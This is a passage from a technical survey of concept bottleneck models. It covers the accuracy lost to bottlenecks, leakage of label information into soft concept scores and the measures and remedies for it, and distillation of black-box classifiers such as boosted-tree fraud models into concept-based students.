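The label predictor then learns to use other inputs only for information that the correct concepts don't provide. In a bird classification test with 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck. It predicted the concepts about as well as the independent bottleneck did and responded to corrections.

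It also used the concepts in much the same way. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for a species. Two independent bottlenecks with different random starting points shared 4.5, and without the extra loss the overlap was only 2.0.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that with an incomplete list every model explains its answers only partly, so developers may as well choose the more accurate one. But the two explanations are incomplete in different ways. The independent bottleneck's answer follows entirely from its displayed scores, even when the answer is wrong. In the other model, the units responsible for the additional 26 points have no names, and a user cannot check them. The extra accuracy may justify this for identifying birds, but not for a radiologist who needs to know whether a hospital's stamp on the film influenced the grade.

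### Learning from a more accurate teacher

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to recover accuracy without a side channel. Their framework, CBM-Suite, first trains a small network to reproduce the similarity scores that a vision-language model such as CLIP gives to each image and concept phrase. Next it trains a teacher, which is an ordinary linear classifier on the backbone's features. This is also called a linear probe. Finally it trains the label predictor's weights $W_f$ to match both the true labels and the teacher. For one image with concept scores $\hat c$ and raw teacher scores $r$, the loss in standard notation is

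$$\alpha\Big[\text{CE}(y,W_f\hat c)+\lambda\lVert W_f\rVert_1+(1-\lambda)\lVert W_f\rVert_2^2\Big]+\beta T^2\,\text{KL}\big(p_T(r)\,\|\,p_T(W_f\hat c)\big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy with the true label. The two terms after it keep the weights small and push many of them to zero. The last term is the distillation loss, where KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The function $p_T$ turns raw scores into these probabilities at temperature $T$.

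The table shows average accuracy over ten runs with a ResNet-50 backbone. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

| Dataset | Bottleneck without teacher | Bottleneck with teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% |
| Places365 | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% |

Distilling from the teacher closed about a third of the accuracy gap on ImageNet100 and an eighth on Places365. Larger gains would be surprising, because distillation changes only the last layer. It can improve how that layer uses the concept scores, but it cannot add information that the scores lack.

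The student may also learn the teacher's flaws. *AnyBottle* (2026), which likewise trains a bottleneck to match a black box, warns that if the teacher relies on a shortcut, a faithful bottleneck may reproduce it instead of exposing it. Tapli and colleagues leave open whether their distilled models exploit label information hidden in the concept scores. Distillation cannot add such information, because the concept scores have already been trained, but it could teach the last layer to use any that is there.

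### When "no loss" means little

Some bottleneck models report almost the same accuracy as the network they started from. This can be true and still be uninformative. In many recent models, the concept scores are a linear function of the backbone's features, $W_c h$, and the label predictor is linear too. Leaving out the constant terms, the final output is

$$W_f(W_c h)=(W_fW_c)h=Wh,$$

which is just a linear classifier on the backbone. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. If there are at least as many concepts as features and $W_c$ has full rank, then for any linear probe $W$ there is a $W_f$ that reproduces it exactly. What the concepts are called makes no difference.

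Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a version of this for completely random concepts. Suppose that a linear classifier computes the score $w\cdot h+b$ from $d$ features, and that developers draw the entries of $W_c$ at random for $k$ concepts. The expected squared error of the best linear approximation from those concepts satisfies

$$E(k)\le \lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{for } k<d, \qquad E(k)=0\quad\text{for } k\ge d,$$

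where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and the label-free model for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts. Its sparse label predictor gives that model some protection, because it has too few weights per class to reproduce an arbitrary linear classifier.

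The length of the concept list may therefore explain part of the accuracy that papers report. When Debole and colleagues restricted three machine-labelled models to the 112 standard bird concepts, the models were less accurate than in their original papers, which used up to ten thousand. The researchers suspect that a longer list retains more information about the label even if its entries are meaningless.

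Researchers can test for this by replacing the concepts with nonsense. Tapli and colleagues used random strings such as "psybxtfoxqxlw" in one test and terms from a Wikipedia article on Roman law in another. Their linear model still classified more than 85% of ImageNet100 photographs correctly. They then added a non-linear function to the concept predictor, so the algebra above no longer applies, and nonsense concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to around 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so the non-linear function reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

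The non-linear step also changes the estimate of how much accuracy is lost to the bottleneck. With relevant concepts and no teacher, the linear version reached 87.96%, 3.3 points below the probe, while the non-linear version was 9.0 points below it. The 3.3-point gap is hard to interpret as the accuracy lost by using named concepts, since the linear model did not depend on their names.

Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at a fixed number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class. With $M$ classes,

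$$\text{NEC}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_j \mathbf 1\big[(W_f)_{ij}\neq 0\big].$$

They recommend five concepts per class, so that a person can inspect every concept behind an answer. Displaying only the top five concepts of a model that uses more does not achieve this. They found that in bird classification, deleting all but the five largest weights per class changed 49% of the label-free model's predictions and 81% of LaBo's. It changed 0.12% of the predictions of their own model, VLG-CBM, which they had trained with five concepts per class.

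The table gives accuracy at five effective concepts. The random model has an untrained concept layer.

| Dataset and backbone | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 trained on birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

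The limit works fairly well on ImageNet, where random concepts fall far behind, but it fails in the last row. That backbone had already learned to separate the species, so a few random combinations of its features identified 68.9% of the birds, 15 points more than the label-free model did with real concepts. VLG-CBM's 75.8% looks much less impressive when random concepts come within 6.9 points of it.

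A low NEC also offers no protection if the concept labels themselves reveal the class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced VLG-CBM's concept names with random text before labelling, and shows examples that the model still classified correctly from one or two concepts. This happens because VLG-CBM's object detector searches each training image only for the concepts listed for its true class. If a concept is on only one class's list, only images of that class can receive it, so a false detection identifies the class as well as a correct one does.

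*Clarity* (2026) argues that high accuracy and sparsity cannot compensate for concepts that don't match the images, since a model could achieve both with a concept precision of zero. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) restructures the bottleneck as a hierarchy of small decisions, each with its own concepts, so that irrelevant concepts from elsewhere cannot contribute to a class's prediction. With random concepts, these models reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is lower than an ordinary bottleneck with the same budget but still high for concepts that mean nothing.

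### Where the cost is small and where it is large

A bottleneck loses little accuracy when the concepts nearly determine the label and the model can detect them. On the knee X-rays, for example, the 2020 bottleneck models were at least as accurate as an end-to-end network. The loss is largest when many classes share the same coarse concepts and the model passes on only a yes or no for each concept.

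The reported accuracy loss also depends on the pretrained models. Tapli and colleagues combined four backbones with four vision-language models on ImageNet100. With ResNet-50, the bottleneck scored 1.2 points below the linear probe when SigLIP supplied the concept scores and 5.7 points below when SAIL did. With SigLIP and a stronger backbone (Perception Encoder), the bottleneck reached 96.14%, compared with 96.56% for the probe.

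There is reason for caution about the small gap of 0.4 points, because the smallest losses came from models whose scores, by one measure, barely distinguish relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. Tapli and colleagues measured how clearly a few concepts stand out in each image, using the entropy of the 100 highest scores (lower is better, and the maximum is about 4.61). With SAIL, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for Roman law terms. The difference was small with SigLIP (4.49 against 4.53) and almost zero with CLIP (4.479 against 4.480). The tests with nonsense concepts used only SAIL, and with SigLIP a nonsense list might do nearly as well as a relevant one.

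Alshami and colleagues make a cleaner comparison, because all three of their datasets have human concept labels and every model uses a ResNet-50 backbone. They trained three hard and three soft bottlenecks, including a concept embedding model, and averaged each model's results over three runs. The table shows the range of task accuracy within each group.

| Dataset | Concepts per class | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks | Black box |
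|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.56 | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 4 | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 0.25 | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

On birds, where the list of concepts is complete, the bottlenecks lost almost no accuracy compared with the black box. But the black box was fairly weak, about nine points less accurate than the end-to-end network that Koh and colleagues trained in 2020, and the bottlenecks might have fallen further behind a stronger one.

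Pascal-Part, which labels the parts of everyday objects and animals, has far more concepts per class, yet the soft models lost 6 to 9 points of accuracy and the hard ones 19 to 37. Having many concepts is evidently not enough to preserve accuracy. The hard models all predicted 96% or 97% of the concepts correctly but differed by up to 18 points in task accuracy, so missing concepts cannot be the whole explanation. Alshami and colleagues note that hard bottlenecks are also difficult to optimise.

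On PartImageNet, the accuracy loss comes almost entirely from missing concepts. The dataset has only 40 coarse part labels for 158 classes, and a predictor trained on the true labels reached only about 12% accuracy. The hard models detected 98% of the concepts correctly and came within a few points of that limit. The soft models used the same 40 concepts but scored about 60 points above the limit, only 2 to 6 points below the black box. Since the true concepts can't support that accuracy, most of it must come from other information in the soft models' concept scores.

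## Do the concept values mean what their names say?

The extra information in the soft models' scores on PartImageNet is an example of leakage. Leakage is easy to miss because a score can carry extra information and still be correct.

Suppose that, for the four equally common bird species from the previous section, a model gives every bird of a species the same "red crown" score.

| Species | Red crown | Striped chest | Score for "red crown" |
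|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | 0.1 |
| B | no | yes | 0.3 |
| C | yes | no | 0.7 |
| D | yes | yes | 0.9 |

Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no, so concept accuracy is 100%. But each species has its own score, so even a linear label predictor can identify the species every time. With true yes-or-no values, it could do so at most 50% of the time.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, quantify this as concept-task leakage (CTL), which is the information that a score contains about the label beyond what the true concept contains. As a share of all the information needed to identify the label, it is

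$$\text{CTL}=\frac{I(\hat C;Y)-I(C;Y)}{H(Y)}.$$

Identifying the species takes two bits, so $H(Y)=2$. The score supplies both bits and the true concept supplies one, which gives $(2-1)/2=0.5$. For a model with several concepts, CTL is the average of this value across them.

The "red crown" score also reveals whether the chest is striped. Among these species, knowing the true crown colour is no help in guessing the chest pattern, yet scores of 0.3 and 0.9 always go with stripes. This is inter-concept leakage, where the score of concept $i$ contains more information about another concept $j$ than the true value of $i$ does:

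$$I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j).$$

Here the left side is one bit and the right side is zero.

Leakage can mislead a user in two ways. First, the label predictor can identify all four species from the "red crown" score alone and give "striped chest" no weight, so anyone who reads the weights will conclude that the chest is irrelevant. Second, a true correction can make a right answer wrong. If a user looks at a bird of species C and confirms the red crown by changing its score from 0.7 to 1, the answer changes from C to D, the species with the highest red crown score.

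### Leakage without training on the label

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that training the concept predictor first, without the label, is not enough to prevent leakage. Researchers had hoped it would be, because in joint training the predictor can reduce the label loss by adding to the concept values any information that helps identify the label.

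Mahinpei and colleagues used a set of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, that contained no 4s or 5s. The concept predictor learned two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct value of both was "no" for every image. Those correct values can't be used to predict whether a digit is odd or even with better than 50% accuracy. But when the researchers froze the concept predictor and trained a label predictor on its probabilities, the label predictor was right on 69% of test images.

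The probabilities were useful because they varied with the shape of the digit. A score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary for 4s, and this distance differs between a 1 and an 8, for example. The score correlated at −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the digit images vary most. A classifier given only that position correctly identified digits as odd or even 86% of the time.

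This example is extreme because the concept predictor never received a positive case, and the amount of leakage depended on the network and its training. But concepts defined by random planes through the space of images also leaked, and leakage increased with the number of concepts. This helps explain why the nonsense concepts in the previous section supported such high accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that, because of leakage, a model's score for "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors and the disease are barely correlated in the data.

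Their other main experiment removed a concept that the task needs. The label was "yes" when at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A model given the true values of the two concepts cannot exceed an AUC of 0.875, because half the time exactly one of them is positive and the label depends on the missing third quantity. A jointly trained bottleneck with soft scores reached 0.999. Each of its two scores predicted the third quantity with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score with information only about its own concept would have had 0.5.

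Giving the model an extra unnamed unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem. In some runs the unit did not learn that concept at all, and sometimes it contained information about the two named ones. Making the concepts uncorrelated, a technique called concept whitening, did not help either, because two uncorrelated quantities can still contain information about each other.

### Concepts read from the wrong part of the image

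A concept score can also be free of leakage and still not be based on the concept it is named after. Margeloiu and colleagues examined this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the maps as suggesting that concept scores were often not based on meaningful parts of the image under any of the three training schemes. Independent training otherwise came closest to the intended behaviour, because joint and sequential training tended to encode extra information about the input.

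In 2025, Raman and colleagues followed this up by testing locality, meaning whether a concept's score depends only on the part of the image that shows the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga cites their results as evidence that soft scores may also depend on other parts of the image.

Leakage measures cannot detect this fault. For example, a model might score "grey legs" from the bird's head. If every training species with that kind of head has grey legs, the score can match the true value exactly, so concept accuracy is perfect and CTL is zero. The standard bird labels include parts that are out of view, so a model practically has to infer those parts from visible ones to match the labels. The fault shows up when the model is tested on a bird with a familiar head but legs of a different colour.

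### Why accurate concepts can still leak

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires a score to contain enough information to recover its concept, but doesn't limit what else the score contains. In the worst case, one score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

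To measure the excess, they chose properties that were not on a model's concept list. If $N$ is such a property, the measure is

$$\frac{I(N;\hat C\mid C)}{H(N)},$$

the share of the uncertainty about $N$ that the scores remove for someone who already knows the true concepts. In the four-species example, with "red crown" as the only listed concept and "striped chest" as $N$, it is 100%.

Images in the MPI3D dataset show a robot arm with an object, and the task is to name the object's shape. The listed concepts were properties such as colour and size, which barely predict the shape, yet an ordinary bottleneck named the right shape in 99.9% of images. Concept accuracy could not distinguish the models in the comparison, because all of them predicted the listed concepts with 100% accuracy. But their share of extra information about an unlisted property, the object's position on the horizontal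 axis, ranged from 0% to 43%.

The ordinary bottleneck's scores even reduced the uncertainty about position on the vertical axis by 7.4%, though that position had no bearing on the label. As with the digits, information leaks into soft scores partly because nothing in training removes it.

### What it costs to stop the leak

The simplest remedy is to round the scores before the label predictor receives them. Species C and D then both have a 1 for "red crown", CTL falls to zero, and accuracy drops to 50%, the most that the concept alone allows. In Galliamov and colleagues' bird results, a jointly trained bottleneck identified 70.8% of the species with soft scores and 65.0% with hard ones.

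Hard concepts can leak as well, but only through mistakes. Suppose none of the four species has a yellow bill, but the model wrongly reports one for C and D. Its reports then contain one bit of information about the species, although the true concept contains none. A rounded score that always equals the true value cannot leak in this way, so concept accuracy is a much better safeguard for hard concepts than for soft ones. It is still imperfect when the list of concepts is long, because a few values will usually be wrong.

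Mahinpei and colleagues nevertheless advise against always discarding the soft scores, because if the label predictor does much better with them than with hard scores, the concept list probably lacks something that experts could name.

Rounding has another cost, which Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez addressed in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). Imagine a blurred photograph of a bird that is either yellow all over or grey all over, with equal probability. If the model decides on the crown and the breast separately, half of the possible outcomes combine a yellow crown with a grey breast or the reverse, and no species matches. Their autoregressive model predicts the concepts one after another, each from the image and the concepts already decided:

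$$p(c\mid x)=\prod_j p(c_j\mid x,c_1,\dots,c_{j-1}).$$

An autoregressive model predicts concepts in sequence, so once it has predicted a yellow crown, it will predict a yellow breast. For tasks that the listed concepts cannot solve, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel. Galliamov and colleagues object that the side channel makes corrections less effective and that predicting concepts in sequence makes them harder to separate. In their own runs, though, the autoregressive model identified 76.1% of the birds, more than the soft bottleneck did.

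The other approach keeps soft scores and penalises the excess. Almudévar and colleagues give every concept two fixed targets, $t_j=3$ if it is present and $t_j=-3$ if it is absent. They then add to the usual losses a term proportional to

$$\gamma\sum_j (z_j-t_j)^2,$$

where $z_j$ is the raw score. Unlike an ordinary concept loss, the penalty pulls the scores of species C and D to the same value, and random noise added to the scores drowns out small differences that remain. It also simplifies corrections. A user's "yes" sets the score to 3, which is a value the label predictor has learned to use.

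The table compares these Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models with others. "Extra information" is the measure defined above, averaged over unlisted properties that relate to the label. The bird models used only 12 of the attribute groups as concepts.

| Model | Extra information, MPI3D | Task accuracy, MPI3D | Extra information, birds | Task accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
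| Concept embedding model | 43.2% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Autoregressive model | 28.2% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the strong penalty removed all the measured leakage but left the model right only a quarter of the time, which is too inaccurate to be useful. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy is not a flaw, because that accuracy had come from information that the concepts don't name. Their explanation is fair, but it means that the list of concepts is wrong for this task, and no penalty can fix that. On birds, the trade-off between leakage and accuracy was milder, and models with a weak or medium penalty also gained more from partial corrections than the ordinary, autoregressive and stochastic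 models did.

The penalty doesn't always work. On CIFAR-10, its strongest version only reduced the extra information from 18.5% to 17.6%, and accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

Galliamov and colleagues report that a different penalty both reduced leakage and raised accuracy. In bird classification, it raised the accuracy of a jointly trained soft bottleneck from 70.8% to 72.7%. The Oracle Impurity Score, which measures whether concept scores are more closely related to one another than the true concepts are, fell from 4.69 to 2.01.

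There is reason to doubt that the penalty removes leakage in general. It penalises all information in the scores about the image but rewards information about the label. It therefore rewards a "red crown" score for separating species C from D, even though that separation is leakage. The impurity score would not detect this because it measures only relations between concepts. Galliamov and colleagues also found that the ordinary bottlenecks compressed the image more than the penalised ones, so the improvement cannot come simply from discarding information. They describe the accuracy gains as uniform, but accuracy fell for several models on a dataset of animal photographs.

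The length of the concept list affected impurity more than the penalty did. Removing the half of the bird concepts that best predicted the species raised the unpenalised model's impurity score from 4.69 to 16.29, and the penalty reduced it only to 13.26.

### The case for keeping some leakage

The position paper by Espinosa Zarlenga, which defends extra information as a remedy for incomplete concept lists, does not defend all leakage. It calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part $\bar C_i$, which a correction overwrites, and a remainder $R_i$, such that two conditions hold:

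$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C),$$

$$I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}).$$

The first condition, sufficiency, requires the remainders to contain all the information about the label that the true concepts lack. The second, localisation, requires the part a user can overwrite to add as much information about the label as the true concept would. The subscript $-i$ means all concepts except $i$.

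In the four-species example, suppose "red crown" is the only concept, passed on as exactly 0 or 1, and one unnamed unit is on for B and D. The crown supplies one of the two bits needed to identify the species and the unit supplies the other, so both conditions hold. If a user corrects the crown from "no" to "yes" on a bird that the model took for B, the answer changes to D, as it should.

If the unnamed units can identify the species by themselves, sufficiency still holds, but the crown score adds no information. Localisation fails, and correcting the crown score may leave the answer unchanged. A crown score of 0.7 or 0.9 fails for a different reason. The missing bit is stored in the score itself, so a user who overwrites the score also erases the bit.

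Harmful leakage occurs in trained models. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, several leaky designs stopped improving with corrections. These included joint bottlenecks that pass on logits, models with many unnamed units, and concept embedding models trained without random corrections. Adding the loss described earlier, which trains the label predictor on corrected concepts, made all three improve with corrections again.

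In a further experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga used the same loss to train an ordinary network, with no concept loss, while overwriting some of its units with true concept values. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the units tracked the concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, compared with 93.9% for an independent bottleneck's scores. The paper presents this as evidence that the loss encourages localisation. But the result also weakens the paper's use of corrections as a sign of interpretability, because it shows that a network can respond well to corrections even when the values it displays beforehand are much less reliable.

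Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that complaints about interpretability are unfalsifiable, because critics rarely define the term. But one version of the complaint is easy to test. If a model gives different answers for two images with the same concept values, the concepts did not determine those answers. The Sidechannel Independence Score from the previous section is a test of this kind, and a model with 500 influential unnamed units could not do well on it.

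The conditions for benign leakage also do not restrict what the extra information is. If a clinic's stamp predicts severe arthritis in the training films, it is information about the label that the concepts leave out, so the unnamed units must include it to satisfy sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general, although they are the main concern for the radiologist.

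### Testing the repair on cartoon robots

It is hard to check on photographs whether leakage makes up for a missing concept, because nobody knows the complete list of relevant concepts. *Measuring What Matters* instead uses drawings of fictional robots, which belong to one of two types according to a known rule about their body parts. One relevant concept is whether the feet are pointy or flat. The incomplete version of the concept list replaces it with the six specific foot shapes that occur in training. 40% of the test robots have a foot shape that is not on the list, so all six foot concepts are "no" for them.

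Before any corrections, the ordinary bottleneck classified 77.6% of the test robots correctly and the concept embedding model 85.8%, close to the black box's 88%. Leakage therefore closed most of the accuracy gap between the ordinary bottleneck and the black box. After an oracle corrected the concepts, the ordinary bottleneck reached 85.7% and the concept embedding model 87.6%. But when the concept list included the right concept, the corrected ordinary bottleneck reached 92.0%, more than any of the leaky models achieved without that concept.

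This is because leakage helped mainly with familiar robots. In four training runs, the embedding model was right on 90% to 91% of robots with familiar foot shapes but only 71% to 83% of the others. Its vectors did contain the missing information, since a probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointy from flat almost perfectly. But a probe trained on familiar feet was right only 30% to 90% of the time on unfamiliar ones. The label predictor had also learned from familiar feet, so it made little use of the information. Naming the concept lets a person supply its value for a foot shape that was not in the training data.

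*Measuring What Matters* also tests for dependence on leakage by correcting a model with its own answers. If a model gives "pointy feet" a probability of 0.7, the program enters "yes". No concept switches between yes and no, so a model that used only the concept values should give the same answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that the program selected for correction. CLIP produced the machine labels, and the bottleneck trained on them was the label-free model.

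| Concept labels | Model | Its own rounded answers | True values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct list, true labels | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Correct list, true labels | Concept embedding model | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Machine labels | Label-free model | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Machine labels | Concept embedding model | −3.6 | −1.0 |

With true labels, the embedding model lost a lot of accuracy when it received its own answers, but correct values raised accuracy by more than that loss. With machine labels, even correct values lowered accuracy. The same pattern appeared in a single training run on photographs of 25 bird species, where correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a bottleneck with human labels from 39.6% to 70.6% but cut that of a label-free model from 84.8% to 44.5%.

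Some of this damage may come from the percentile rule rather than from leakage. The rule sets corrected label-free scores to extreme values, and many of these together may form a combination that the label predictor has never received. Either way, accurate feedback from a user makes the model worse.

Leakage is thus a reasonable fix when the user mainly wants accurate answers on familiar kinds of input, corrections leave the extra information intact, and the label predictor has trained with corrected concepts. It is a poor fix when the kinds of input may change or the user needs to know everything that influenced the answer.

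### When a low leakage score is misleading

Developers can check for leakage with several measures. Parisini and colleagues report that CTL and its counterpart for pairs of concepts strongly predict how models respond to corrections, and that concept embedding models leak substantially whatever their settings. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure based on information theory and validates it on synthetic data. All such measures have to be estimated when scores are continuous, and this is harder when each concept is a long vector.

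The CTL formula can miss leakage in two ways. It subtracts one total from another, so a concept predictor's mistakes can cancel out its leakage. If errors remove half a bit of legitimate information about the species and leakage adds half a bit, the result is zero. The formula also averages over single concepts, so it misses information that is spread across several scores and can be read only when the label predictor combines them.

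More seriously, a low score may mean only that the model doesn't use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* computed the scores for four designs on the incomplete robot task, in one training run. In the table, ICL (inter-concept leakage) is the extra information that two predicted concepts contain about each other.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
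| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based bottleneck learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together. It appears almost free of leakage only because it predicts the label from the image. At the first correction, it switches to predicting from its concepts. When it was given its own rounded concept predictions on this task, its accuracy on the selected robots fell by 6 points. The ordinary bottleneck lost no accuracy, although its CTL was 30 times higher.

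The results of Almudévar and colleagues for the same design suggest the opposite. On Shapes3D, the energy-based model retained 47% of the information about unlisted properties, compared with 18% for the ordinary bottleneck and 46% for a network with no concepts. The datasets differ, and CTL concerns the predicted concepts, whereas Almudévar and colleagues examined the internal representation behind them.

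Their measure can also mislead in the opposite direction. In the MPI3D results above, the ordinary and autoregressive models had the same amount of extra information, about 28%, but the ordinary model classified the shape correctly in 99.9% of images and the autoregressive model in only 24.2%. The autoregressive model rounds its concepts before predicting the label, so the extra information in its representation did not affect the prediction.

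## How can a concept-based student learn from a black box's outputs alone?

A student that explains a classifier already in use sometimes has only that classifier's outputs to learn from, either because a vendor offers the classifier as an online service or because the classifier has no internal layers to search for concepts.

### The distillation objective

Developers run a collection of inputs through the teacher and record its score $t(x)$ for each one. They also need concept labels $c$ for those inputs, which can come from people or from other models. The student has the two parts of an ordinary bottleneck, and training minimises

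$$\lambda\,L_D\big(f(g(x)),\,t(x)\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_C\big(g(x),\,c\big).$$

The distillation loss $L_D$ measures how far the student's score is from the teacher's, and $L_C$ is the concept loss. A high $\lambda$ gives more weight to fidelity and a low one gives more weight to accurate concepts. The objective is almost the same as for a joint bottleneck, with the teacher's score in place of the true label. However, $\lambda$ multiplies the concept loss in the joint bottleneck, so 0.5 here corresponds to 1 there.

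For a yes-or-no task such as fraud detection, the usual distillation loss is cross-entropy. If $s$ is the student's score, then

$$L_D=-t\log s-(1-t)\log(1-s),$$

which is lowest when $s=t$. If the teacher's score is 0.7, a student that outputs 0.9 has a higher loss than one that outputs 0.7, although both scores round to "fraud".

The choice of inputs matters, because a student can match the teacher on every input that developers try and still differ elsewhere. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that most students of this kind only have to agree with the teacher on a finite set of examples. Teachers can also be overconfident on examples whose labels they have already received. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) describes this problem in large pretrained models for tabular data, and collects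 their scores only on examples whose labels they have not received. When the aim is to explain a classifier already in use, the simplest solution is to query it on new inputs, since distillation does not require their true labels.

If no suitable data are available, developers can generate some. *TabKD* (2026) divides each feature of a table into ranges and trains a generator to produce records that cover every pair of ranges, favoring records on which the student and teacher disagree. The method doesn't use concepts, and a concept-based version would also need someone to label the concepts in each generated record.

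### Why boosted trees need this approach

A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. It has no activations from which to compute a concept activation vector. Its score also stays constant until a feature crosses one of the trees' thresholds, so the score's derivative is zero almost everywhere and cannot measure sensitivity to a concept.

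Boosted trees are nevertheless often the best choice for tabular data. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of model on about 5.5 million transactions from an online retailer, 2% of them fraudulent. With thresholds set so that each model wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate transactions, boosted trees built with LightGBM caught 68.3% of the fraud, a neural network 65.6%, and a concept bottleneck 60.6%. Boosted trees also need little compute and run on ordinary processors, so *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) distils newer tabular models into them.

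Someone with access to the trees themselves can instead compile any boosted-tree model into a single decision tree that always gives the same output. Vidal and Schiffer showed this in 2020, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. But the tree still splits on the original features, so a fraud analyst can't learn from it whether the order looked suspicious because of the delivery address or the device.

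### ConceptDistil and labels from fraud analysts

Bento and colleagues wanted explanations that fraud analysts could use, so they chose six concepts: good customer history, high-speed ordering, and suspicious delivery, device, email and items. Analysts labelled these concepts in 2,643 transactions, far too few to train the student. The student's training set had 460,000 transactions, selected because the retailer's earlier fraud system had been least certain about them.

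They filled the gap with weak supervision, training on many imperfect labels produced by a model or a set of rules. They trained random forests, another kind of tree-based model, on 1,934 of the analysts' transactions, then used them to estimate the probability of each concept in all the others. On 506 transactions held back for testing, the forests' average AUC was 75.7%, where 50% is chance. A neural network trained on the forests' labels reached 78.1%, an improvement Bento and colleagues attribute to the much larger number of examples.

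The forests also received information that the student lacks, including which fraud rules a transaction had triggered and what a human reviewer had decided. This may have improved the labels, but it could also have changed what they mean. If reviewers rejected most orders with suspicious emails, a forest could learn to infer "suspicious email" from the rejection. The concept label would then contain information about the fraud decision that is not in the email.

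In the student, all concepts share the first layers of a network, and each concept then has several layers of its own, which output its probability $\hat c_i$. A separate set of layers takes the original transaction and computes an attention weight $\alpha_i$ for each concept. These weights are positive and sum to 1, and the student's fraud score is

$$s=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\hat c_i.$$

For simplicity, suppose there are only three concepts, with probabilities of 0.9 for a suspicious email, 0.2 for a suspicious device and 0.1 for a good customer history, and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The score is $0.63+0.04+0.01=0.68$. An analyst can see which concepts the student detected and that the email contributed almost all of the score.

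Because the score is a weighted average, it can never be higher than the highest concept probability. A bigger problem is that no concept can count against fraud. The analysts found a good customer history in 28% of legitimate transactions and 14% of fraudulent ones, yet in this formula a good history can only add to the fraud score, though the student can reduce its weight. The attention layers also receive the whole transaction, which makes them a side channel. A later section discusses whether this undermines the explanation.

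Bento and colleagues compared three ways of training the student. The joint and two-stage versions follow the joint and sequential schemes for ordinary bottlenecks. In the joint version, the distillation loss can change the concept scores and damage the concepts, which Bento and colleagues call "task contamination". The blocked-gradient version also trains both parts together but prevents the distillation loss from changing the concept predictor.

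They measured fidelity as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two scores, so a fidelity of 91% means the student's score is off by 0.09 on average. The unconstrained student in the table is an ordinary neural network with no concepts.

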